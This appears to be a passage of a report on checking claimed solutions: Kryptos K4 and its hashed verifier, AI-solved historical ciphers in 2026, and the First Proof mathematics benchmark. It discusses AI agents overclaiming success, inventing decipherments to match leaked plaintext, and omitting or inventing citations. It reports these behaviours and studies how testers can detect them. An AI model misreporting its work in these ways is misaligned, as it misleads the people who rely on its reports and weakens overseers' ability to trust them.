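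Language models make this worse because they write fluent English. A chatbot can compose 97 letters around EASTNORTHEAST and BERLINCLOCK without deciphering anything, then describe a procedure that supposedly led there. One person who announced a solution online listed the presence of "Berlin" and "clock" as one of its merits, though both words had been public for a decade. They would have been strong evidence if the solver had fixed a method before Sanborn released them, since a wrong method would produce the five letters of CLOCK by chance only about once in 12 million tries. Now that the words are public, readers can't know whether a solver set a crib aside to test the method.

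An older cipher also attracted many false solutions. In November 1969 the serial killer known as the Zodiac sent a newspaper a message of 340 symbols. Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke (2024), in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher*, describe how they solved it after 51 years, and estimate that others had made hundreds or even thousands of attempts and purported solutions. Robert Graysmith published the best known of these in a 1986 book, where he wrote that two members of the American Cryptogram Association had verified it. Oranchak and colleagues found no evidence of this outside Graysmith and his book. The FBI examined his text and concluded that he had forced the solution, since almost any random words could be arranged to make as much sense. The message was more than three times as long as K4, but length does not prevent false solutions when the solver can rearrange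 letters at will. Oranchak and colleagues therefore require not only that the text be readable, but also that the message be long enough for the method and that the method not produce another equally plausible text.

Another of Sanborn's enciphered messages, K5, may one day provide a test for K4 solutions like the tripod tablet that confirmed the values for Linear B. K5 is also 97 letters long and shares some words with K4 in the same positions. Paradigm has the ciphertext and plans to release it. If Sanborn enciphered both messages in the same way, a method fitted only to K4 would probably produce nonsense when applied to K5.

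### Found but not solved

In the summer of 2025 Sanborn, nearly 80, put the answer up for auction. The listing mentioned that some of his coding charts were at the Smithsonian's Archives of American Art. The novelist Jarett Kobek and the playwright Richard Byrne (Zona Motel, Maren and Escoria, 2025) noticed this. Byrne photographed the papers, and Kobek later saw that they included taped-together scraps of the K4 plaintext. On 3 September the two men emailed the text to Sanborn, who confirmed it. According to Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA's Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years*, he had put the scraps among his donated papers by mistake while being treated for cancer.

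According to RR Auction's *Kryptos K4* (2025), Sanborn had to show CIA officials in 1990 that his messages were inoffensive, so he cut the sentences into strips and taped them together out of order. This let the officials check the words without easily remembering the message. Byrne said that he and Kobek needed the published cribs to make sense of the strips. They too had some freedom in arranging the text, so Sanborn's confirmation mattered.

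The auction house insisted that K4 had been "discovered, not solved". It had a commercial motive, since it was about to sell the secret, but the finders agreed. "There's no way on earth that this is a cryptographic solve," Kobek said, adding that they had never claimed otherwise. Schneier (2025), in *Part Four of The Kryptos Sculpture*, also credits them with research rather than cryptanalysis. In Dunin's experience, claimants who can't show a method "get booed out of the room", and her rule is that having the words without the method does not count as solving K4.

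That rule is partly about sportsmanship, but it is also a sensible standard of evidence. Outsiders don't have the plaintext, so they can check a claimed solution only by running its method themselves. Kobek and Byrne had the right plaintext and were honest about where they got it. An AI agent that found such scraps online and invented a decipherment to match would also have the right plaintext, but it would have lied about its work. A tester could detect the lie by checking a log of what the agent read.

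The Smithsonian sealed the files for 50 years at Sanborn's request. Kobek and Byrne refused to sign nondisclosure agreements but said they would not publish the text. The sale went ahead in November 2025, but it covered Sanborn's whole Kryptos archive instead of only the K4 secret. An anonymous bidder paid $963,000, about twice the top estimate of $500,000 (WBUR, *Info to decipher secret message in sculpture at CIA headquarters*, 2025).

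### A verifier that nobody can read

In June 2026 the buyer was identified as Paradigm, a Californian firm that invests in cryptocurrency. Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione* (2026) covered the purchase and the accompanying online challenge. Until then, solvers had depended on Sanborn to check their solutions. He told Roeder that he could no longer recite the plaintext but knew enough of it to judge submissions. Paradigm replaced him with an automatic check and says that its staff have never seen the answer.

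Paradigm set up the check by giving Sanborn a new computer, into which he typed the plaintext. A new computer is less likely to carry software that could copy what he typed, but outsiders still have to trust that the program on it did only what Paradigm describes.

The program then put the plaintext through SHA256, a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, a text that differs by one letter gives an unrelated one, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the number. The program could therefore pass on the hash without the plaintext. However, someone with the hash could still test guesses by hashing a billion candidate texts on a home computer and looking for a match.

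To prevent this, the computer sent the hash to a Google service that holds a secret key. The service combined the hash with the key to make a tag, and only the same key can make the same tag. When a visitor submits a guess, the system can hash it, have the service make a tag, and compare it with Sanborn's tag. A thief who stole Sanborn's tag could not test guesses on their own computer without the key. But the original hash passed through Google's service, so anyone who recorded it there could test guesses without the key. If Google or Paradigm lost the key, nobody could use the tag to confirm a correct solution.

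Paradigm wiped the laptop afterwards, so that nobody could recover the plaintext from its disk. Here again the public has only Paradigm's word.

Finally, each guess costs $1, so submitting millions is expensive. Submitting the result of every ten-letter Vigenère key would cost about $141 trillion, but a solver with the right method would not need to, since almost all the wrong keys would give gibberish. The fee mainly stops people from using a computer to write endless fluent texts around the cribs and submitting them all. It does little to discourage confident claimants, who used to pay Sanborn $50.

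Cryptographers call a sealed answer of this kind a *commitment*. It should be hiding, so that nobody can read the answer early, and binding, so that whoever sealed it cannot change it later. First Proof used encryption for a similar purpose when it posted the answers to its first batch of mathematics questions in advance. Paradigm's system is good at hiding but less good at binding, because nobody outside can check the tag without the key. The public must trust that the website still compares guesses with the text Sanborn entered. Paradigm could fix this by having Sanborn publish a hash of the plaintext combined with a long, secret random string. The string would prevent people from testing guesses against the hash, and once Sanborn revealed the plaintext and the string, anyone could check that the answer had not changed.

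The verifier also protects only its own copy of the plaintext. Schneier's *Jim Sanborn Is Auctioning Off the Solution to Part Four* says the items announced for auction included the handwritten plaintext. Sanborn told Roeder that there was a copy in an envelope somewhere, and Kobek and Byrne also know the text. Anyone who has the text could get a "yes" for a dollar, since the verifier checks only the text, not how the person got it.

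### What a "no" leaves out

A solver who recovers 96 of the 97 letters gets the same "no" as one who types at random. This could easily matter, because Sanborn has made mistakes before. Everyone who solved K2 in the 1990s read its last words as "west ID by rows". In 2006 Sanborn explained that he had left a letter off the sculpture, and that the message should end "west X layer two". The early solvers had the right method and keyword and nearly all of the plaintext, and they agreed with one another because they all worked from the same faulty ciphertext. A verifier holding Sanborn's intended text would have rejected all their solutions. If he made a similar mistake when carving K4 or typing the answer into the laptop, the verifier may keep rejecting the best possible solution, and nobody could detect the error from the tag.

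The verifier cannot safely give partial credit either. If it reported which letters were right, a visitor could submit 97 As, then 97 Bs, and so on, and have the whole plaintext after 25 guesses, for $25. Less detailed feedback, such as a mark for each line, would reveal the plaintext more slowly but still help guessers. A human examiner with the plaintext and the solver's notes can recognise a good method that went wrong at one letter, but then the examiner has to know the secret.

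Paradigm thinks AI-assisted attempts may be failing partly because solvers have no way to tell whether their tools are improving. It therefore made ten practice puzzles in the style of Kryptos, PK1 to PK10, ordered from easiest to hardest. According to Paradigm's *CTF Challenge* (2026), the contest opened on 12 June 2026, the first person to solve each puzzle wins $1,000, and attempts are free and unlimited. There is no prize for solving K4 itself.

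The puzzles are better suited than K4 to comparing agents, because an agent may solve the easy ones and fail on the hard ones. The public leaderboard is a poor record of honesty, though, because it lists winners and omits people who were sure of a wrong answer. Attempts are also free and unlimited, so people may submit answers they don't believe. A tester could learn more from the same puzzles by allowing each agent one final report per puzzle, with a stated confidence, and keeping the log of its work.

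### K4 as a test of an agent

K4 still appears to be unsolved. Paradigm's *About Kryptos* lists it as such, and no confirmed solution had appeared by October 2026. A tester could give it to an agent today and ask for a report. If the agent claimed to have the plaintext, the tester could use the verifier to settle the claim for a dollar, even if the agent were the first to solve K4. This makes K4 a safer test than a famous open problem with no answer key.

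If the verifier rejected a solution, the tester would have to read the log to judge the agent's honesty. If the agent tried thousands of methods, kept the one that gave the most readable English and then reported a unique solution, it overclaimed. If it settled on its method using half of the cribs, checked it on the other half and reported both steps, it was probably just unlucky. An agent that reported only which ciphers the cribs exclude would not need the verifier, but someone would have to check its reasoning by hand.

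One failure is also weak evidence of how often an agent makes false claims. If an agent fails on K4 and claims success, its measured false-claim rate is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. With two false claims in five failures on the practice puzzles, the interval would still run from about 5% to 85%. Running the agent on K4 a hundred times would give a more precise figure, but only for K4. Models' training data probably covers K4's fame, its cribs and its many false solutions. An agent that has learned to avoid overclaiming on Kryptos may still overclaim on an unfamiliar cipher.

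## Old ciphers and secrets that AI solved in 2026

Jim Sanborn could tell people whether they had solved K4. Nobody can do this for most old ciphers, because the people who wrote them died without leaving anyone the plaintext. AI models solved several such puzzles in 2026, and outsiders could still check the results because each solution was a rule or a key that they could apply themselves.

### Two lines of numbers

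The Cyphral Distich is a cipher with two lines of 32 numbers each, from *Logopandecteision* (1653), a book by the Scottish writer and committed royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart. The magazine *Notes and Queries* published it as an open problem in 1899, and the cipher historian Klaus Schmeh later put it among his top 50 unsolved messages. People had tried and failed to match the numbers to letters by counting frequencies.

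Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, describes how Anthropic's model found the answer. The cipher follows 32 paragraphs that Urquhart called Proquiritations, most of them ending in a wish. The i-th number in a line picks a word in the i-th paragraph, and the first letter of that word is the i-th letter of the message. The first number is 5, for example, and the fifth word of the first paragraph begins with O. The second line goes through the same paragraphs again:

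| Paragraph | Number in line 1 | Letter | Number in line 2 | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | O | 25 | M |
| 2 | 3 | G | 15 | A |
| 3 | 27 | O | 13 | K |
| 4 | 38 | D | 6 | E |

The first line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second reads "make him the supreme ruler of this land".

Fable 5.1 took 44 minutes and used 176,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Jaff did not intervene. He had asked the model to choose an unsolved cipher and solve it. He told it to look up Fable's best results in mathematics and said that a cipher should be easy by comparison. He also told it to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers and ones that thousands of people had already worked on, such as K4. Telling a model that a task should be easy may encourage it to claim success, but avoiding ambiguous ciphers made a false claim easier to catch.

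A wrong rule would give 64 more or less random letters. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so the chance that 64 random letters form readable English is about 1 in 2²⁰⁵. But a solver can try many rules. If 1,000 texts might have served as the key, with 1,000 ways of counting through each, choosing among them takes 20 bits. Jaff also notes that one position works only if the Latin phrase *hinc inde* counts as a single word, and allowing one of the 64 positions to shift by a word either way adds 7 bits. Even if the model could have tried a trillion times as many rules, which is another 40 bits, 138 of the 205 bits would be left, and the odds against a lucky reading would be more than 10⁴¹ to 1. This rule leaves no choice after the first, unlike forced solutions to K4, which involve a new choice for almost every letter.

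Jaff cites the length of each line, exactly 32 letters, as further evidence, but any rule that takes one letter per number would produce lines of that length. The rhyme and the match between 32 paragraphs and 32 numbers are better evidence. The royalist sentiment adds little, because a model that invented a plaintext for Urquhart would probably have made it royalist too.

### Nine unread letters

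Urquhart left a longer cipher, the Cyphral Octastich, in *The Jewel* (1652). The cipher has 285 numbers, and the book has 284 numbered pages. Fable 5.1 found that the same rule works with pages in place of paragraphs, and that the message is an eight-line prayer for Charles II ending "Amen, so be it". Jaff published the model's report, which at the start describes the cipher as solved "all but nine letters".

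The model gave a count of how well the rule fitted. Urquhart usually picked the first word on the page that began with the letter he needed, and at 231 of 275 readable positions the number pointed exactly to that word. At the other 44 it was one to three words off, which the model put down to hyphens, ampersands, paragraph numbers and an untranscribed Greek phrase in the online text it had used. (Taking nine from 285 leaves 276, so the model's total is one short.)

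The model then listed what did not work. In the fifth line, the rule gives CONERTHTO where there should be ordinary words. The model wrote that it had tried several explanations, including misprinted numbers and shifted pages, but none gave English. One word came out as IRSH instead of IRISH. From position 159 onwards, every number fits the page before the expected one. The model also wrote that it had found no free page images, so confirming the doubtful positions would take a physical copy or a modern edition.

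This is a good partial-progress report, with enough detail for a reader to work out whether the allowances matter. Specifying which 44 of 275 positions to adjust, which of six shifts to use for each, and where the page numbers slip takes about 300 bits. The redundancy of 275 letters of English is about 880 bits, so the reading is still well supported. However, only the model's logs could show whether it tried the explanations it listed.

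Later checks mostly supported the report. A reader obtained scans of Glasgow University's copy of *The Jewel* and found that the difficult positions again gave CONERTHTO, so the online transcription did not cause the unread letters. The model could not have established this without a physical copy. The next letters fit the one-page shift, but the first of them depends on how you count a word broken across two lines, so the model was too confident in calling the rest of the line certain. The page numbers run without a gap, so a missing page does not explain the shift. In November, David Oranchak, one of the solvers of the Zodiac cipher, worked through both of Urquhart's ciphers and concluded that the solutions appear to be correct.

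Another reader suggested reading CONERTHTO as "Conerth to", with Conerth as a variant of a family name. People defend bad solutions to K4 in the same way, and it was better to leave the letters unread.

kjfriedo pointed out in *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém* that the Distich's history is less clear than its solution. The British Library's copy of the 1653 book lacks the cipher. A copy in the National Library of Scotland reportedly has it, but Oranchak could trace the cipher only to an 1834 edition. If somebody added the Distich after Urquhart's death, the decipherment would still be right, but the author and date given for the Distich would be wrong.

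### A letter to Marmont

In March 1809 Austria was about to attack France's allies, and General Auguste de Marmont was in Dalmatia with Austrian territory between him and every other French army. Napoleon ordered his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send Marmont the positions of the French and allied forces in cipher. A letter that fits this order survives as a single plate in a French military journal of 1969. The letter has one line of plain French followed by 24 rows of numbers, letters and invented signs.

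*Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) explains how GPT-6 Astra read the enciphered letter in about six hours. Church is an AI engineer who had never broken a cipher. The model built on work by the historian Daniel Tant, who had already published values for 33 of the signs, which cover 435 of the letter's 1,300 units. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* makes it sound as if the model started from nothing, reporting that Church gave it one prompt and one image. The hardest step for earlier solvers may have been finding the text. The most recent notes on the cipher contain the sentence "There is nothing to work on", because their author could not find an accessible copy of the ciphertext. That was an honest abstention, but a plate showing the ciphertext was online in a French academic archive.

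The cipher is homophonic: common letters have several signs each, so counting how often each sign appears reveals little. Astra cut the plate into rows, transcribed it, and reduced 175 slightly different marks to 155 signs by merging those it judged to be the same. It kept Tant's values fixed and guessed the rest. A program then changed the guesses repeatedly and favoured changes that made the text look more like French. Some signs kept spoiling otherwise good sentences, and 29 of these turned out to stand for whole words, such as *vous* and *général*. Astra checked each proposed value against every place where the sign occurs.

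Church told Live Science that there is "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent and historically consistent text. He is right about the letter as a whole. If each of the 122 signs that Tant had not explained could stand for any letter or any of 1,000 words, specifying them all would take about 1,220 bits. The 865 units that Tant's table does not cover have more than twice that much redundancy, if French is about as predictable as English. But this argument is much stronger for common signs than for rare ones. A sign that occurs once can take any value that suits its sentence, and a wrong letter in a name or number may leave the sentence readable. Church discusses the reading's "soft spots" in a separate section.

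He also published a script that regenerates the reading, so anyone can confirm that the key turns the transcription into French. But the model made that transcription, from an image with about nineteen pixels per sign. An independent check would need a new transcription from the plate.

Church asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who runs the list of unsolved ciphers on the website Cryptiana, to verify the solution. DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) reports, citing Church, that Tomokiyo marked the entry as solved and corrected its date from 1807 to 1809. The troop numbers, generals' titles and positions in the plaintext had suggested late March 1809. Such details are useful evidence for a solution only if the solver did not use them to choose between readings. Astra compared its text with historical sources as it worked, and took some of its French letter statistics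 from Marmont's own memoirs, so the historical details are not a fully independent check on its solution.

### An Enigma message with a near-twin

Church had got the idea from Carter Leffen, another newcomer to codebreaking, who had used Astra to read a German army message of 10 July 1941. The Germans had enciphered it on the Enigma machine, in which rotating wheels and a plugboard changed the substitution with every letter. The message, which researchers call MVUEH, is 82 letters long, and every attempt to break it since 2005 had failed.

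Weierud (2026) checked the solution in *The MVUEH Break*. He publishes unbroken messages on his website, and Leffen had asked Astra to see whether it could break any of them. Researchers already had the key for most of that day's messages, and in 2017 Alex Shovkoplyas had broken SIPVX, the message after MVUEH in the log, which used a slightly different key. Neither key worked on MVUEH. Astra suspected that MVUEH and SIPVX said much the same thing, so it used a repeated place name, ROSENOW ROSENOW, as a crib (a guess at part of the original text). It wrote software to simulate the Enigma and the Bombe, the wartime machine that searched for keys, and found a key with a different wheel order from the other two.

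The plaintext was almost identical to that of SIPVX, so most of the answer had been known for nine years. A model could have come close to it by copying the SIPVX text with small changes, but it could not have invented the key. An army Enigma of the period had about 10²³ possible keys. Roughly 1,700 of them would turn a given stretch of 14 letters into ROSENOWROSENOW by accident, so matching the crib doesn't prove that a key is correct. But there is practically no chance that one of those 1,700 would also turn the other 68 letters into German. Anyone with an Enigma simulator can therefore check the result in a minute, and Weierud wrote that it was "immediately clear" that the key was correct.

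The break also helps explain why earlier attempts failed. The transcription of the ciphertext contained several errors, and the Enigma's left-hand wheel, which seldom moves, had turned at the 72nd letter.

Weierud also went through the model's logs. In one of them, Astra identified volumes in the German Federal Archives that might contain the original message, but wrote that it had not found the image and that the archive's viewer had not shown the scans. The volume numbers are correct, but they do not appear on Weierud's website, and he could not tell where Astra had found them. The archives hold some of the division's messages in cleartext. If Astra had read this message there first, its account of the break would be misleading, though the key would still be right. When he wrote, Weierud was still analysing the logs and could not tell whether Astra had accessed the digitised archives, but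 he praised the model's work highly.

### The seeds of the elliptic curves

In October 2026 a Claude model solved a puzzle that had no message to read. Many websites prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, which are equations with carefully chosen constants. The US standards agency, NIST, published a set of these curves in 2000. Each came with a 160-bit number called a seed, and Valsorda, a cryptographer, explains that hashing the seed with the SHA-1 function gives some of the curve's constants. The hash was meant to stop anyone from picking the constants directly. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and sceptics feared that it had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness.

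Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the usual story about the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, which was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". According to Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026), an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning this story. In under half an hour, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator initialized from the clock. Leaving out the false story may have helped, but only another run with the story included could show that.

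Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, wrote his own program to test it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The program starts drand48, a standard random number generator, with the time in seconds since 1970. It splits the output into 20-byte blocks and tries each block as a seed until one gives a valid curve. When the time is set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd block is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Five other start times yield nine more published seeds.

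There were about 63 million (2²⁶) seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the program tries 8,000 (2¹³) blocks for each second, it can produce about 2³⁹ blocks. The chance that a particular 160-bit seed is among them by accident is 1 in 2¹²¹, and the method reproduces ten seeds. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any of the decipherments, because nobody has to judge whether a text reads well or a historical detail fits. The seeds had been public for 26 years and served as an answer key, but the short procedure that produced them was unknown.

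Recomputing the seeds shows how they were generated, but it doesn't explain every choice the NSA made. The standard omits roughly half the blocks that pass all the known tests. At the start time for P-256, for instance, the 876th block also gives an acceptable curve, but the NSA skipped it. Valsorda has found no good explanation for this and suggests that the NSA's software may have had a bug. To check whether the skipping could hide a deliberate choice, he assumed that the NSA could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 acceptable blocks. That gives it 26 + 4 = 30 bits of freedom, whereas the best-known proposal for planting a weak curve needed 70. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) lists other gaps that remain after Anthropic's work, including one seed from a separate family of curves.

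### The failures that nobody publishes

Tomokiyo told AFP that AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Church mentions that Daniel Bourdeau had read all or part of more than thirty ciphers in a few weeks, apparently with AI models.

These cases don't show how often models falsely claim a solution. Suppose people set models to work on old ciphers 1,000 times and 50 attempts succeed. The public sees 50 solutions whether the other 950 attempts ended in admissions of failure or in confident false solutions that users checked and discarded. The Kryptos evidence is skewed in the opposite direction, because Sanborn heard only the claims of success.

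Some failures were recorded. Jaff had spent months trying to get models to solve an important cipher, and no other leading model he tried produced a solution he could verify. He doesn't say how many attempts he made or how many ended in a false claim. Astra picked MVUEH because it looked the most promising, and twelve other Enigma texts remained unbroken, as Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026) noted. Tomokiyo's blog, Cryptiana (2026), reported early in the year that an AI had failed at a simple puzzle in which the exponents 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1 stood for the letters of ENIGMA.

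To measure false claims, someone would have to fix a list of ciphers in advance, run a model once on each, and publish every final report. The models also could not pick their own targets, which Jaff and Leffen allowed, because a model would avoid the puzzles it was most likely to fail.

### Testing older models on solved ciphers

Once someone has solved a cipher, a tester can use it on models whose training ended earlier. A model trained only on data from before 31 August 2026, when Jaff published, cannot have learned the solution to the Distich from his article. For the Enigma message and the Marmont letter the date is mid-September, and for the seeds it is mid-October. With models trained only on old text, a tester could run the same test on ciphers that people solved long ago. The tester would have to cut off the model's internet access, supply any books or images needed to solve the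 puzzle, and keep a log of the work.

Several of these puzzles would test honesty as well as skill. If a model applied Urquhart's rule to the Octastich and reported smooth English where the rule gives CONERTHTO, it would have invented the words. If it gave a nearly correct plaintext for MVUEH but no working key, it probably adapted the text of SIPVX. For the curve seeds, the tester could include the false story about the joke. If the model claimed to have found the sentence, the tester could check the claim in a fraction of a second by hashing it. The tester could use the Marmont letter to test calibration by asking the model for a separate confidence for each of the 122 signs that Tant left unexplained.

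Four puzzles are too few to estimate a model's false-claim rate, but the dozens of solutions published in the autumn of 2026 would help. If a model failed on 40 ciphers and falsely claimed success on 10 of them, the rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 41%. Some AI could solve each of these ciphers, however, and a model might make more false claims on harder ones.

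## First Proof: unpublished mathematics and a penalty for wrong proofs

A reader can test a cipher key by applying it and seeing whether the text makes sense. Proofs are harder to check, because one false step can invalidate a long proof that otherwise reads well. In 2026 a group of research mathematicians started First Proof, a project to measure how often AI systems' proofs are right, using problems that their contributors had solved but not yet published. The project ran three batches of ten problems that year and tightened the rules each time. By October, systems lost points for wrong proofs, and one of the five systems declined to answer half the problems.

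### February: ten questions and an open week

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents the first batch, ten questions from the team's own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less. Many were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. One was whether every network contains a sizeable group of points with few links among themselves, with exact definitions of "sizeable" and "few". The team posted the answers in encrypted form, as a commitment like the one for K4, and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Anyone could take part with any system. Nobody supervised the attempts, and the organisers did not grade them.

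Eight of the ten questions asked for a yes-or-no answer and a proof. Random guessing would get about four of those eight answers right, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence that a system solved the problem. The proof must also be sound, and it may look nothing like the author's, so Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that human experts would have to do the grading.

OpenAI gave the problems to a model that it was still training. OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026) presented the model's "solution attempts" for all ten. A week later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five attempts, on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, that the company thought had a high chance of being correct. It had at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct too, but the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis changed its mind. Several more attempts were still under review.

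OpenAI corrected itself quickly and said which problem it had got wrong, but the episode is better evidence of its staff's judgement than of the model's honesty. Staff had suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier, relayed experts' requests for clarification, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The company also supplied the verdicts "likely correct" and "incorrect". Judging the model's honesty would require knowing what it had said about each proof before anyone chose among them.

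Google's entry, Aletheia, is a research mathematics agent that can withhold an answer. Its developers reported solutions to six problems. On the other four, it either stated that it had found no solution or returned nothing before time ran out. Stating that it found no solution is a full abstention. A timeout doesn't mislead anyone either, but the agent hasn't admitted that it failed to find a solution.

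Aletheia's filter did not catch everything. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats one of its documents on problem 7 as valid and another as invalid. The invalid document contains two proofs. The first has a well-hidden fatal error, and the second depends on the first. GPT-5.4 had trouble stating exactly what was wrong, because counterexamples to that step are hard to find online. It was also easily distracted by a harmless assumption that specialists take for granted. To test whether their checker could find the real error, the researchers had to cut the second proof and state the assumption explicitly.

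Corneli (2026), in *A First Proof Sprint*, gives a problem-by-problem report on another entry. Several AI agents drafted proofs over three days while others looked for gaps to repair. The write-up lists problems 1, 2, 3 and 8 as mathematically closed, by the project's own judgment. It separately records how far the project's quality checks had got, which is useful because it distinguishes proofs the project believed were correct from proofs it had checked.

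The organisers had hoped that mathematicians on a message board would sort the good proofs from the bad. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, they found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, and sometimes found it hard to tell how much of the work humans had done. Scientific American described the results as mixed, and said the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models. For the second batch, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation, ran every system themselves and recruited referees.

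### June: four systems and thirty referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new procedure. Contributors supplied problems with proofs that were at most eight pages long and had never appeared in public. They promised not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except through a service that keeps no data. One expert refereed each human solution before it was used as an answer key, which led to corrections in some of them.

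Contributors also tried the candidate problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of those models solved any of the ten problems that made the final list. The list therefore favors problems that were hard for AI in April, so the June scores probably understate how well the systems would do on an ordinary sample of short research problems. This selection is useful for studying honesty because it leaves more failures to count.

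The organisers accepted only systems that ran on publicly available models. That excluded Aletheia (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*). The four entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses: ProofCouncil, led from ETH Zurich, and one each from UCLA and Princeton. ProofCouncil uses a panel of chatbots from three companies to review and improve GPT's proofs. Each system worked on the ten problems for up to 24 hours on a fresh rented computer, without human help.

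Thirty specialists then read the results, two or three to each solution. They did not know which system had written what, because the organisers had renamed the systems after animals such as Ocelot and Badger. They weighed correctness most heavily. On the basis of their reports, the editors gave each solution one of four grades. "Major revisions" meant that the strategy might work but the proof needed significant repair, while "rejected" meant that nobody could see how to save it. The first two grades in the table counted as passes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, reprint the grades for every problem, which add up as follows:

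| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Princeton | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

ProofCouncil has only nine grades because a technical fault lost its solution to problem 6. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best system's total at "six or seven" out of ten. For seven of the problems, at least one system's solution passed. None of the four systems made substantial progress on problem 4, which is in metric geometry.

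The systems submitted 39 solutions, and 22 of them failed. The only missing answer was lost to the fault, so no system declined to answer a problem. If the systems presented all 22 failed solutions as complete proofs, the false-claim rate was 100%. But that figure would be unfair to them, because the rules required ten solutions from each system and the grading scale had no option for "I could not prove this".

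The referees often found that a solution covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but the hardest one only briefly, sometimes with the remark that it followed from "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers for results that those papers do not contain. Such a citation is a confabulation even if the theorem happens to be true. An appeal to "standard arguments" is an overclaim if the system had no such argument in its record, which can be checked because First Proof published the logs.

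Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team reviewed the four problems that ProofCouncil had not solved. 王 reports that Schmitt thought the AI had never found the one clever idea that the human proof needed on some of them. On others, it had the right approach but could not complete the details. An attempt of the second kind would make a good partial-progress report if the system identified which details it could not complete.

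### Correct and uncited

Problem 2, in discrete geometry, resembled one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already solved and published. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions followed his paper almost line by line, with the same terms, such as "bends", and even the same letters for objects, but did not cite it. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism.

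All three solutions passed with minor revisions, which was fair mathematically because the proofs were correct. But they failed to credit Schwartz for an idea, a serious omission because readers would attribute it to the system. The referees caught this because they knew the literature.

Whether the systems were dishonest depends on how they got the proof. They could download papers during the test. If a log shows that a system opened Schwartz's paper and then wrote a proof from it without citing it, the report contradicts the log. If the proof came from the model's training data, the model may have been unable to say where it had learned it. The reader is misled either way, but the agent could easily have told the truth only in the first case.

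The organiser Lauren Williams was, according to 王, surprised to find citations badly lacking throughout, not just in problem 2, and the models invented references even when instructed to check.

### Referees as an answer key

Nature called the June test the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The grading takes the most work. Judging 39 solutions took 100 referee recommendations, and Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings, Harvard FAS reported.

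If the two best recommendations count as a pass and the other two as a fail, the referees agreed on all but one of the 39 solutions. The exception was UCLA's answer to problem 7, which two referees would have passed and one would have sent back for major revisions. The AI judges in *OpenProblemBench* agreed far less. The referees met in person and could ask one another mathematical questions, so their opinions were not fully independent. They might also all miss an error as well hidden as the one in Aletheia's proof. Still, on short proofs in their own fields, experts appear to be a much more consistent standard for grading than models are.

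In September, Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness, Ansatz, on all ten June problems with web access switched off and reported ten passes. Nine were proofs that the harness's own AI verifier had accepted, and the tenth was a partial result that the team chose to count. They disclosed both facts in their abstract, but no outside expert graded the proofs, and they did not use "pass" in the same sense as the June referees.

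In a variant of the same harness, each agent reviewed its own intermediate results, and together the agents rejected 3 out of 831. A fresh copy of the model then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The team had picked some of the 206 deliberately, so this does not imply an error rate of 10%. One of the rejections undermined a whole solution, which reduced the variant's total from seven problems to six. An agent that accepts its own lemmas this readily will overclaim even when its claims match its notes, because the notes are wrong too.

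### October: a wrong proof costs points

The third batch raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems tested, again for up to 24 hours without human input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on its own with a single prompt. Anthropic's harness, Siege, used Claude Opus 5.5. ProofCouncil returned with newer models, including Astra. MerLean, another academic harness, also used Astra, and Humanize used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

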